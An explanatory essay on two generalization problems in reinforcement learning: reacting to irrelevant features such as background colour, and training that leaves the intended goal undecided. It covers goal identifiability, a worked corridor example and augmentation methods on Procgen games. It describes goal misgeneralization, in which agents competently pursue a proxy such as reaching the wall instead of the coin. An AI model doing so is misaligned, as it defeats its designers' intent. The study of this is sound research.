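# Irrelevant variation and undecided goals: two generalization problems in reinforcement learning

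## What should not matter and what the task is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the rule that sets the reward, lets the agent practise in some situations, and then uses it in new ones, where it may fail in more than one way. For example, a video-game character might learn to run and jump through obstacle courses to fetch a coin that is always at the right-hand wall. If someone then repaints the background, the character may start falling into pits it used to clear. If someone moves the coin instead, the character may still clear every pit but run past the coin and stop at the wall.

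The falls come from a reaction to something that should not matter. The run to the wall happens because nothing in practice settled whether the task was to fetch the coin or to reach the wall. Both are problems of generalization, that is, of how learned behaviour carries over to new situations. A popular remedy for such problems is augmentation, which means training on altered copies of what the agent sees (recoloured, shifted, cropped) while treating the correct behaviour as unchanged, or as changed in a known way. It is much less obvious whether the agent can also learn from altered copies which task the designer meant, and the answer depends on some definitions.

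### States, rewards and levels

The *state*, s for short, is everything about the agent's surroundings that affects what happens next. In the game, it consists of the positions of the character, the pits, the enemies and the coin. The *observation* is the part that reaches the agent, here a picture of the screen. The two can differ, since an enemy may be just outside the picture. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts from this general case, where the agent has to keep a running summary of what it has seen, and then simplifies to the case where the observation reveals the whole state. People who train agents on images often take a shortcut and call a stack of the last few frames the state, as Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus do in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020). Under that convention, repainting the background changes the state, even if everything in the game stays in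 the same position.

An *action*, a, is one move. A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing moves: π(a | s) stands for the probability that it takes action a in state s. After each move the *reward function* R hands back a number, say 1 for touching the coin and 0 for anything else. The *return* adds up the rewards of a run, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a coin touched on the agent's third move contributes 0.9² = 0.81 to the return, and one touched on its tenth move contributes about 0.39, so the agent earns a higher return by reaching the coin sooner. The *value* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected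 return.

A *level* is one instance of an environment, such as one obstacle course or one maze layout. It fixes where the agent starts and how its actions lead from state to state. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward function out of the level, so that one can compare what different reward functions would call for in the same levels. The paper uses *goal* to mean a reward function, without implying anything about what happens inside the agent. The *intended goal* is the reward function that the designer means the agent to pursue.

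### Nothing is a nuisance in itself

Think of repainting the background as a function f that takes a state and returns an altered state, with a second argument ν for the particular alteration (which colour, which picture). Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call such an f *optimality-invariant* if, for every s and every ν,

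V(s) = V(f(s, ν)) and π(a | s) = π(a | f(s, ν)).

A *nuisance feature* is a feature that can change without affecting the best action or that action's value under the intended goal.

Raileanu and colleagues write the formula for the agent's own policy and value function. Taken literally, it would not count the background as irrelevant for a half-trained agent that wrongly reacts to it. To define irrelevance, the equations therefore have to describe optimal behaviour. For an agent still in training, they are a requirement that a training method can push it towards meeting.

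States that share a best action may still need to be told apart if the value of that action differs between them. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare several ways of grouping states. Planning over groups that share both the best action and its value always yields an optimal policy, but planning over groups that share only the best action may not. Suppose two rooms each contain a lever, and pulling it is the best action in either room, but one lever gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 1. An agent that cannot tell the rooms apart will still pull the lever once inside, but from the corridor it has no reason to prefer one door to the other. Kostrikov and colleagues use a stricter condition, requiring Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every action, including the bad ones.

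All these versions have a reward function buried in them. V is an expected return, a return is a sum of rewards, and so nobody can check the equations before someone has supplied R. With a different R, different alterations pass. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, give the example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen, for which new wallpaper changes nothing relevant. They make this exact with *bisimulation*, a relation that holds between two states if each action earns the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent next states. But now give the same robot the job of finding and replacing faded wallpaper. The pixels are the same and the walls are suddenly the whole point. They have become a *goal-defining feature*, one on which it depends what counts as success. (Plenty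 of features are neither. A pit changes the best action, so it is no nuisance, but it has no part in defining success.)

Training data can show what coincided with success without showing what success consisted in. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) describes a method that splits the state into a relevant part and an irrelevant part that carries no information about the reward. This criterion is sensible for wallpaper. In the coin game, however, it would classify reaching the right-hand wall as highly relevant, because doing so always coincided with the reward during training.

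In augmentation, someone has to judge what matters to the task. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the transformation as chosen to preserve the task-relevant properties of the observation, so whoever chooses it needs to know the task. Transformations that are safe in other settings can fail in reinforcement learning. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but, as Raileanu and colleagues note, mirroring the agent's view swaps the rewards for moving left and moving right. One could fix this by swapping the two actions as well, but that also requires knowing the task.

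### Which goal did training single out?

In the coin game, "reach the right-hand wall" is a *proxy goal*, meaning a reward function that differs from the intended one but calls for the same, or nearly the same, behaviour in most or all training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level a *distinguishing level* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended one. In all other levels, training never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. The definition is deliberately asymmetric, so a level can be non-distinguishing even if some policies that are optimal for the intended goal are not optimal for the proxy.

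There will usually be many rival goals, so it helps to collect them all. Let D be the training information, whatever form it takes: rewards received, demonstrations by an expert, a person's verdicts on pairs of runs. Define

C(D) = {R : the behaviour that is optimal under R fits D}.

*Goal identifiability* is the condition that all members of C(D) agree on what to do in deployment. Two rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor count as agreeing, because they lead to the same behaviour. More generally, training does not have to determine a single reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. The same training information can therefore be enough for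 one deployment but not for another.

The coin game fails the test, as some arithmetic shows. Each run can be described by two discounted counts, one for touching the coin and one for reaching the wall, which a candidate reward weights by w₁ and w₂. During training, the coin and the wall always came together, so every run has counts of the form (x, x) and is worth (w₁ + w₂)x. Training can therefore reveal only the sum of the weights. The weights (1, 0), which reward only the coin, (0, 1), which reward only the wall, and (3, −2), which penalize reaching the wall, all sum to 1 and fit equally well. Once the coin moves, runs with counts (x, 0) and (0, x) become possible, and the candidates value these runs differently.

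More practice of the same kind would not have helped. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second environment allows differences between runs that no combination of differences in the first could produce, some wrong reward is consistent with even unlimited feedback from the first environment but would be ruled out by feedback from the second.

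Changed dynamics can cause a similar problem even when no new object appears. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, and its average reward in the training data is 1. Both places might give a reward of 1, or the first might give 10 and the second −8. In a new environment where the action always leads to the second place, its reward could therefore be 1 or −8, and no amount of the old data can determine which. Skalse and colleagues show that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, even complete knowledge of Q in training does not constrain the action's expected reward wherever its transition probabilities differ in deployment.

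Identifiability also depends on which candidates we allow. If C(D) can contain any function, it will include goals such as "fetch the coin, except on backgrounds nobody has used yet", and almost nothing is identifiable. Larian and colleagues avoid this by fixing the list of features in advance. Some restriction of this kind is always present, even if it is unstated.

If the goal is not identifiable, an agent that is fully capable in training may still learn the wrong one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. They prove that if the two goals diverge badly elsewhere, a training method that may output *any* agent that is fully capable in training may output one that pursues the wrong goal outside it. This shows only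 that the failure is possible. Real training methods have inductive biases, built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, which may happen to produce an agent that pursues the coin. Identifiability is not enough for safety either. If levels that distinguish the two goals are present in training but very rare, the goal is identifiable in principle, but an agent that always runs for the wall loses so little reward that training may never correct it.

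### Three kinds of failure

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) separates failures of capability from failures of goal. In a *capability failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible in the new situation. One example is the character that falls into pits after a repaint. Another, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use for contrast in *Goal Misgeneralization*, is an agent that gets stuck in one spot when it sees its surroundings upside down. An agent that fails in this way can cause harm only through incompetence.

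*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in situations unlike training competently pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. To define competent pursuit, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it came from something optimizing some reward function with how probable it would be if it came from a mechanism optimizing nothing. If the first explanation makes the path more probable on average and the agent still earns little reward, it has misgeneralized its goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, since otherwise the problem is again one of capability. Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) treats goal misgeneralization as one case of the broader question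 of how to predict from an agent's training history what it will pursue in unseen environments.

A *wrongly written reward* is a fault in the designer's rule. Suppose the designer wants the agent to reach the coin but writes a rule that rewards distance covered to the right. An agent that runs past the coin is then doing what the rule rewards, and further training will only make it better at this. In goal misgeneralization, the rule correctly rewards reaching the coin and gives nothing for reaching the wall. We can tell the two apart by checking whether the bad behaviour scores well under the written rule. This works only if the rule is right even in levels nobody had in mind when writing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this for distinguishing levels, but concede that in practice reward functions may be misspecified in just such corner cases. A designer who never imagined a coin away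 from the wall could easily have written a rule that gives a reward of 1 at the right-hand wall, noticed no difference in training, and ended up with an agent that behaves exactly the same way.

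## A seven-cell corridor: when altered copies can decide between two goals

In a smaller version of the coin game, the agent can only step left or right along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right. The ten training levels differ in the floor pattern and in where the agent starts (cell 0, 1 or 2), but the coin always lies in cell 6. The designer wants the agent to reach the coin, and the proxy goal is to reach the right end. In all ten levels, the agent achieves both goals by stepping right.

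The learner in this example sees one demonstrated move per level and gets no rewards. The demonstrator knows the intended goal and makes the correct move 95% of the time. Before the first demonstration, the learner assigns the proxy nine times the probability of the intended goal. The factor of nine is arbitrary, but favouring the proxy is realistic. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn in many cases, because they rely on simpler features or are achieved more often.

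### Eighty levels, and then one more

Bayes' rule says how the odds should change after each demonstration:

new odds = old odds × P(move | coin goal) / P(move | right-end goal)

If we paint each of the ten levels in eight colours and copy the demonstrated move to each version, we get 80 levels. In each of them, a step to the right has the same probability under both goals, so the ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 eighty times leaves them at 9 to 1 for the proxy, and adding more colours wouldn't change them.

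The copies are still useful because they count against rules that depend on colour. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a cross-shaped grid in which the agent starts at the tip of one arm and must reach a green square in the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own starting arm and background colour, so on the direct routes the colour alone predicts the correct move. An agent trained almost only on these routes mastered all four levels but failed on a white background. Practice from the other arms, in every colour, worked like adding recoloured copies and made the agent much better on white. But if a lamp had always stood on the green square, this practice could not have shown whether the task was to reach the lamp or the square.

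Suppose we add one level to the corridor example, in which the agent starts in cell 4 and the coin lies in cell 2. The demonstrator steps left, a move with probability 0.95 under the coin goal and 0.05 under the right-end goal, a ratio of 19. The odds for the coin goal rise from 1:9 to 19:9, which is a probability of 19/28, or about 68%. A second level of this kind raises them to 361:9, or about 98%, which the earlier 80 demonstrations could not do.

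The result depends heavily on how reliable the demonstrator is. A slip in the first new level would raise the odds for the proxy from 9:1 to 171:1. If the demonstrator is correct only 70% of the time, each correct demonstration in a new level multiplies the odds for the coin goal by 7/3, so it takes three to make that goal more likely than the proxy.

The coin's new position also matters. Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 and the coin is in cell 5. The coin is no longer at the right end, but an agent heading for that end still picks it up as early as possible, so this is not a distinguishing level.

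### An ideal learner is not a neural network

The arithmetic describes an ideal learner that keeps exact odds on two goals. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so this learner ends up with the same odds whichever level comes first. A neural network doesn't keep such odds, and its training history can matter in ways that Bayes' rule does not allow. Brown and Young trained networks to fetch one object in a maze, then a different one in a second stage. If the two objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change which objects the agent later preferred. Preferences from the first stage also persisted when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

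Bayesian theory can still predict something about how networks train. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) analyze an idealized learner that trades the complexity of a policy against its regret, the gap between the return it earns and the best return possible. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They tested this on a network in a small grid, where a piece of cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first learned to move up and left, then to head for the top-left region, and only later to go straight to the cheese. It went through the stage of heading for the corner even though levels with the cheese elsewhere were plentiful from the start.

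For a network, the 80 recoloured levels can even do harm. Suppose an agent trains on rewards and always steps right. If the designer adds one distinguishing level to the original ten, the agent fails in 1 level out of 11, but if the level joins the recoloured 80 instead, the agent fails in only 1 out of 81, which gives training a much weaker signal for correcting it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have theorems on how training can fail to correct an agent when such levels are rare. Painting the new level in the same eight colours restores the old proportion, because 8 in 88 equals 1 in 11.

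### Four kinds of alteration

Recolouring doesn't break the tie because colour matters to neither goal, but other alterations can. They are easiest to compare with a movable object at the right end, so we add a flag next to the coin in cell 6 and make reaching the flag the proxy goal. In one level, the agent starts in cell 2 and the demonstrator steps right. The designer alters the picture and copies the label "right". An alteration matters to a goal here if it changes the best move for that goal.

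| Alteration | Best move for the coin | Best move for the flag | Effect of keeping the label "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint the walls | right | right | The tie remains |
| Move the flag to cell 0 | right | left | The copy favours the coin, correctly |
| Move the coin to cell 0 | left | right | The copy favours the flag, wrongly |
| Move both to cell 0 | left | left | The label is wrong under both goals |

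The same holds for any two goals that fit the training data equally well. If an alteration is irrelevant to both goals, the altered copy leaves them tied. If it is irrelevant only to the intended goal, the copy favors that goal, and if it is irrelevant only to the proxy, the copy wrongly favors the proxy. If it matters to both, the copy needs a new label. For example, the level in which both objects have moved is a correct training example once it is labeled "left", but it leaves the two goals tied.

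Changing the label of the copy with the moved coin to "left" also fixes it, making it a distinguishing level much like the one with the coin in cell 2. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a similar way of making training texts, in which people revise a document just enough to flip its label. This requires someone to know what the new label is.

### Who says that the flag may move?

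The copy with the moved flag separates the two goals even though nobody gave a new demonstration. This complicates a strict division in which augmentation is used only for nuisance features and new levels only for undecided goals.

The same approach works on real data. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue slides. Hospitals stain their slides in different shades, and in the training slides the shade happened to correlate with tumours. Randomly varying the shade raised the score on slides from unseen hospitals to 90.5%, from a previous best of 75.3%. As with the moved flag, the alteration changes the misleading cue and keeps the label. The paper proves for a linear model that such targeted augmentation helps, whereas generic alterations leave the misleading cue in place. Randomizing everything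 that varies between sources fails too, because it destroys useful cues along with the misleading ones.

But the designer has to know already that the flag does not matter. A second designer might build the same corridor but want the agent to reach the flag. If the flag is in cell 0 and the coin is in cell 6, this designer would label the picture "left", while the first would label it "right". The pixels and the ten original levels are the same for both designers, so the labels can only differ because of what each designer wants, and it is the augmentation that supplies this information about the goal.

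If the designer moves the flag in several levels, the learner gets several copies but only one judgement, that the flag is irrelevant, so the copies should together count as one piece of evidence. If designers make such judgements correctly 95% of the time, the learner should multiply the odds of the coin goal by 19 once, however many copies there are. That raises the goal's probability from 10% to 68%, the same as one demonstration in a distinguishing level would. A learner that treated every copy as a fresh demonstration would multiply the odds by 19 each time and soon be almost certain.

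Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, put the requirement in causal terms. Photographs of cows mostly show pasture and photographs of camels mostly show desert, so a classifier may learn the landscape instead of the animal. Moving a cow into the desert would break this link. Randomly changing the colours of the landscape can simulate that intervention, provided the features that come from the animal stay the same. Identifying those features requires strong assumptions about how the images were produced, and Ilse and colleagues concede that these assumptions usually cannot be checked in real applications.

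Some methods try to automate this judgement. For each augmentation in a list, Ilse and colleagues train a classifier to guess which source an image came from, then pick the augmentation that makes guessing hardest. This presumes that whatever identifies the source is irrelevant to the task, which is only partly true of the wildlife photographs that Gao and colleagues study. The background identifies the camera, but it also shows the habitat, which helps to identify the species. Gao and colleagues therefore pasted animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed the same species, a rule that requires some knowledge of animals. Raileanu and colleagues select augmentations by the return that the agent earns in training. This would not help in the corridor either, because an agent that pursues the flag and one that pursues the coin earn the same return in all ten levels.

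So augmentation can decide between two goals, but only by passing on a decision that somebody has already made.

### Mirroring the corridor

Mirroring is a good test of this argument because it is a common augmentation and its effect depends on which proxy we mean. If we remove the flag and mirror one of the ten original levels, an agent that started in cell 1 now starts in cell 5, and the coin is in cell 0.

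Suppose first that the designer also swaps the two actions, so that the label becomes "left". The coin goal agrees with this label, but "move right" and "reach the right end" do not, so the copy is evidence against both. A third proxy, "go to the far end", meaning the end farther from where the agent starts, fits every level and every mirror image. In the original levels the agent starts in cells 0 to 2, so the far end is the right end. In the mirrored levels it is the left end, and the coin is there too. More reflections will therefore never count against this proxy.

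The hand-made level with the agent in cell 4 and the coin in cell 2 does not separate the two goals, because the far end is then cell 0 and both goals require a step to the left. A level that rules out one proxy may therefore not rule out another. Starting the agent in cell 2 and putting the coin in cell 0 would separate these goals.

If the designer forgets to swap the actions, the label "right" is wrong, since the coin is now on the left. Raileanu and colleagues warn about this mistake, and Weltevrede and colleagues point out that wrong training targets can introduce new spurious correlations. Here the new correlation is perfect, because every picture is labeled "right" wherever the coin is. A learner that treats the label as correct will raise its odds for "move right" from 9 to 1 to 171 to 1.

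*MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example from robotics of mirroring done properly. It reflects the camera images, the recorded position of the arm and the demonstrated movements together. The simulated robot arms learned to imitate 200 demonstrations, all from one side of the workspace. One type of policy never succeeded on the opposite side when trained without mirrored copies, but with them it succeeded in 54% of trials on one task and 26% on another. The best results for any policy, with further measures to make it less sensitive to visual changes, were 93% and 35%.

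Even the swap requires knowledge of the task. Zhuang and colleagues reverse sideways movements and some parts of the rotations, but leave the opening and closing of the gripper unchanged. They also assume that the robot should perform the mirrored task. This is reasonable for picking up an object, but a mirrored recording of a car that keeps to the right would teach a car to keep to the left. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) studies tasks whose goals are themselves symmetric, such as a four-legged robot climbing a box in front of it or behind it. It finds that naive augmentation is ineffective in the kind of reinforcement learning it studies, but that with a modified update rule the robot learns nearly symmetrical behaviour. In these tasks the designer has specified both versions of the goal, so the agent does not have to infer whether the mirrored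 one counts.

### Making one of the tied goals easier to learn

An alteration that both goals predict equally well changes nothing for the ideal learner, but it may change a great deal for a network, because it can affect which feature the network learns first. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) again uses cows as an illustration. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network may learn to detect grass. Blurring black-and-white versions of the photographs weakens the fine texture of the grass more than the outline of the cow, so the cow may become easier to learn than the grass.

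Their theory explains why being first matters. During training, the network learns each feature at a rate that depends on how many examples contain it. Once the network classifies all its training examples correctly, by whatever means, the error signal becomes small and learning nearly stops. The network may therefore never learn a rare but valid feature, because it has memorized the noise in those examples instead. Shen and colleagues prove this for a simple two-layer network. In one setting that fits their assumptions, half of the examples contain a common feature and the rest contain various rare ones. The network then fits the training data perfectly but gets roughly a quarter or more of new examples wrong. When altered copies make all the features equally frequent, the network learns all of them and gets almost no new examples wrong.

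They also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. In a fraction of the training images, they added a row of random pixels, in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. During training they shifted only this row, up or down by at most two pixels. In two of the three arrangements they tried, the row always stayed in its own half, so it indicated the animal as reliably as before. The shifts could still improve accuracy on test images without the row, because they made the false cue harder to learn.

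In the corridor, such an augmentation could shift the prior odds of 9 to 1 in either direction, but it would not change the evidence. Blurring might hide a finely drawn flag and favor the coin, or wipe out a small coin and favor the flag. A designer who wants to steer the effect again needs to know whether the coin or the flag matters. These experiments are about image classification, however, and an agent that learns from rewards may respond differently.

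Some methods try to identify irrelevant features by comparing several environments and keeping only the features whose relation to the outcome stays the same. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this might reduce goal misgeneralization. These methods need environments in which the cue and the reward vary separately. But the coin is at the right end in all 80 corridor levels, so comparing them would give no basis for discarding either feature.

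## Image augmentation on the Procgen games

In the corridor, recolouring could teach an agent to ignore colour, but not which of the two goals to pursue. Learning to ignore colour can help a lot in real games, and much of the early evidence comes from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented the games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level's layout, background and object positions from a number. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions.

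In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. With small training sets, nearly all the agents did much better on the levels they had practised, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game. Since then, researchers have usually trained agents on 200 levels at the easy setting, or 500 at the hard one, and measured their scores on unseen levels.

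Training on more levels helps an agent generalize only across the features that the level generator varies. CoinRun, the Procgen version of the coin game, varies the platforms, crates, obstacles and backgrounds, but the coin is always at the far right, so 100,000 levels provide no more information about the coin's position than 200 do.

### What each alteration treats as irrelevant

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, compared ten ways of altering the picture. *Crop* keeps only a random patch, which treats the scene's exact position in the frame and whatever is at the edges as irrelevant. *Colour jitter* adds noise to hue, saturation and brightness. *Cutout* puts a small black box in a random place, which treats whatever it covers as unnecessary. *Flip* mirrors the picture but keeps the action the same, which treats left and right as interchangeable.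 *Random convolution*, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Network Randomization*, passes the picture through a single neural-network layer with random weights, changing colours and textures but largely preserving shapes.

Whether these judgements are correct depends on the game. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. Only a fish's width determines whether the player can eat it, so its colour is a nuisance feature. In Heist, however, each key opens only locks of its own colour, and in Plunder a sign in the corner shows the colour of the ships to attack.

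Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that rotating the picture, like mirroring it, can require a change of action. CaveFlyer looks like an exception for rotation. The player turns a spaceship or moves it along its own axis, so if the whole picture rotates by 90 degrees, the correct action stays the same. Mirroring the picture would change a clockwise turn into an anticlockwise one. Raileanu and colleagues found that rotation worked best for CaveFlyer out of eight alterations, although they do not give this explanation.

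Ma and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for augmenting images. One is to help the agent learn more from limited experience, in which case the alterations should not change the best action or any values. The other is to prepare the agent for differences the designer expects between training and use, such as new background colours. This requires stronger alterations, which may change the best action or the values and make the agent's value estimates noisier.

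### Training directly on altered pictures

Laskin and colleagues call their method RAD. The agent plays the game with unaltered images and records what happens. Before each update, RAD randomly alters the recorded images, and the training algorithm treats the altered images as what the agent saw. RAD applies the same alteration to successive frames so that the agent can still tell from them how objects move. Nothing else about the algorithm changes.

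The table gives average scores on new levels after training on 100 levels, over three runs each.

| Alteration | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Crop | 5.4 | 20.3 | 5.1 |
| Cutout | 2.9 | 17.2 | 5.6 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| Colour jitter | 1.0 | 15.0 | 6.1 |
| Random convolution | 1.0 | 7.4 | 5.5 |

Crop almost tripled the agent's score in BigFish. Doubling the number of training levels without augmentation helped less, raising the score only to 4.3. In StarPilot, a shooting game, crop helped a little, but random convolution cut the score by more than half.

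Scores hardly changed in Jumper, a game in which a rabbit searches for a carrot. With 200 training levels, none of the alterations matched the 6.0 that the agent scored without them. Laskin and colleagues explain that agents in Jumper have to cope with new map layouts, and altering the picture of a familiar map does not change its layout.

### Why the direct method can go wrong

Raileanu and colleagues object that RAD's updates are mathematically unsound for a large family of algorithms. The agents in both studies learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy by making actions more probable if they turned out better than expected. Leaving out some refinements, it maximizes the average of

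[π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] · Â(s, a)

over the recorded moves. Here π_old is the policy that made the moves and π_θ is the policy that PPO is now adjusting. The *advantage* Â(s, a) estimates how much better the action was than the agent's average in that state. The fraction is there because PPO reuses the same moves for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from the one that made them. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the fraction should be exactly 1.

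RAD replaces the numerator with π_θ(a | f(s)), the probability of the action given the altered picture. Suppose the agent jumps with probability 0.1 when it sees the original and 0.5 when it sees a recoloured copy. The fraction is then 5 before any learning. To keep the policy from changing too fast, PPO with its usual setting ignores a good action once its fraction exceeds 1.2, so it would learn nothing from this jump, however good it was. Using the altered picture in the denominator too would make the fraction 1 again, but this is also wrong, because the agent chose its move by looking at the original.

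The objection does not apply to Lee and colleagues' own use of random convolution. Their agent receives each game image through the random layer while it plays, so it chooses its moves based on the altered images.

### Two penalties for inconsistency

The alternative that Raileanu and colleagues propose is called DrAC, for data-regularized actor-critic. (The actor is the part of the agent that chooses actions, and the critic is the part that estimates values.) DrAC leaves the PPO objective as it is, computed on the original pictures, and uses the altered ones only to compute two penalties:

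G_π = KL[π_θ(a | s) ‖ π_θ(a | f(s, ν))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))²

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each action and averages these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities in the first distribution. If the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 on the original and 0.1 and 0.9 on the copy, G_π is about 0.51. If it values the original at 8 and the copy at 6, G_V is 4. Both penalties are zero if the agent reacts to the two pictures in the same way. The full objective is

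J_DrAC = J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V),

with α = 0.1 in the experiments. In each update, the agent's response to the original serves as a fixed target, and the penalties pull its response to the copy towards it.

Neither penalty includes the reward. Both compare the agent only with itself, so it incurs no penalty whether it runs to the right-hand wall or fetches the coin, as long as it does the same against every background. DrAC can make behaviour consistent, but whether that behaviour is right still depends on the PPO term.

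To compare methods across all 16 games, Raileanu and colleagues expressed each test score as a percentage of plain PPO's score on the same game. RAD averaged 131.3% and DrAC 138.1%, each with the best alteration for each game. UCB-DrAC, a version of DrAC that chooses the alteration during training, averaged 139.7%. The standard deviations were between 8 and 11 percentage points, so the ranking of the three is less certain than their lead over PPO. RAD's and DrAC's scores are somewhat inflated because Raileanu and colleagues picked the best alteration for each game by its results on the test levels.

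Both penalties contributed. DrAC averaged 126.6 with only the policy penalty and 115.4 with only the value penalty. The choice of alteration mattered more, since picking one at random for each update gave 103.4. Using crop in every game gave 132.7, a good result for a method that doesn't require choosing an alteration for each game.

The researchers also tested directly whether the agents had learned to ignore backgrounds. They took pictures from training levels, replaced the background with one from another Procgen game, and measured the change in the agent's action probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. The average divergence was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. Some of the new backgrounds contained trees or planets that an agent could mistake for objects in the game, which may partly explain why even the best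 agent reacted to them.

### What the scores reveal about colour

RAD's lower scores with colour jitter and random convolution do not show that colour mattered to the task. In BigFish, jitter roughly halved the score even though colour does not decide which fish the player can eat. The agent may find fish in strange colours harder to spot, or may need more practice to cope with them. In StarPilot, the loss from jitter disappeared when the agent trained on 200 levels, where it scored 20.6 with jitter and 20.3 without augmentation.

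Raileanu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They ran RAD and DrAC with the same two colour alterations, random convolution and conversion to grey, on StarPilot and two other games. RAD did much worse than plain PPO, whereas DrAC did about as well as PPO or better. DrAC's penalties push the agent to respond to the altered picture as it does to the original, so they should have done harm too if the alterations had removed information the agent needed. Much of the damage therefore seems to have come from the way RAD uses the altered pictures.

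A good score does not prove that the altered feature was irrelevant either. Lee and colleagues tested random convolution on a version of CoinRun with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid. The agent did well, even against new backgrounds, although the method randomized the colours. They attribute this to other cues the agent could use, such as where the coins were, since the map always stayed the same. They say the method would fail if good and bad objects differed only in colour.

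This success is worrying for a designer who wants the agent to seek gold. The proxy goal "collect the coin in this place" also fits every level of the experiment, and randomizing the colours makes the agent more likely to learn it because gold becomes harder to recognize. Only the background changed in the test, so a high score does not show which of the two goals the agent learned.

Random convolution is safer for some tasks that involve colour. Lee and colleagues point out that a key and a door of the same colour still match afterwards, because the random layer changes both in the same way. An agent could therefore learn to match colours without relying on any particular one, as Heist requires. Lee and colleagues also leave a tenth of the pictures unaltered during training, and suggest that a larger share would help in harder cases.

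### Choosing the alteration by its results

The best alteration for a game is hard to guess. Ninja and Jumper are both about jumping between platforms, but Raileanu and colleagues found that colour jitter worked best for Ninja and random convolution for Jumper. UCB-DrAC therefore treats the choice as a gambler's problem with several slot machines, in which one has to try every machine but wants to play the best one most of the time. Before update t, it picks the alteration f with the highest value of

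Q_t(f) + c√(log t / N_t(f)).

Q_t(f) is the agent's average return after the last ten updates that used f, and N_t(f) is the number of times the method has picked f. The second term is a bonus for alterations the method has rarely tried, and c sets its size. Q_t(f) covers only recent updates because the agent keeps improving, which makes old returns less informative. In Dodgeball, the method soon settled on crop. In Ninja, where the alterations had similar effects early on, it took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on colour jitter.

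Raileanu and colleagues also tried two more elaborate methods, which did worse. A neural network trained to choose among the alterations averaged 105.3 on the test levels, and one trained to produce altered pictures itself averaged 101.2.

A selector of this kind can detect that an alteration interferes with jumping or dodging, because the return drops. But, as in the corridor, it cannot distinguish two goals that earn the same return. Suppose an alteration makes the coin in CoinRun invisible. An agent that just heads right still collects every coin it reaches, so its return need not fall, and nothing in the return would lead the selector to reject the alteration. The selector might even choose the alteration more often if it also hides distracting backgrounds.

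### New themes with the coin in the same place

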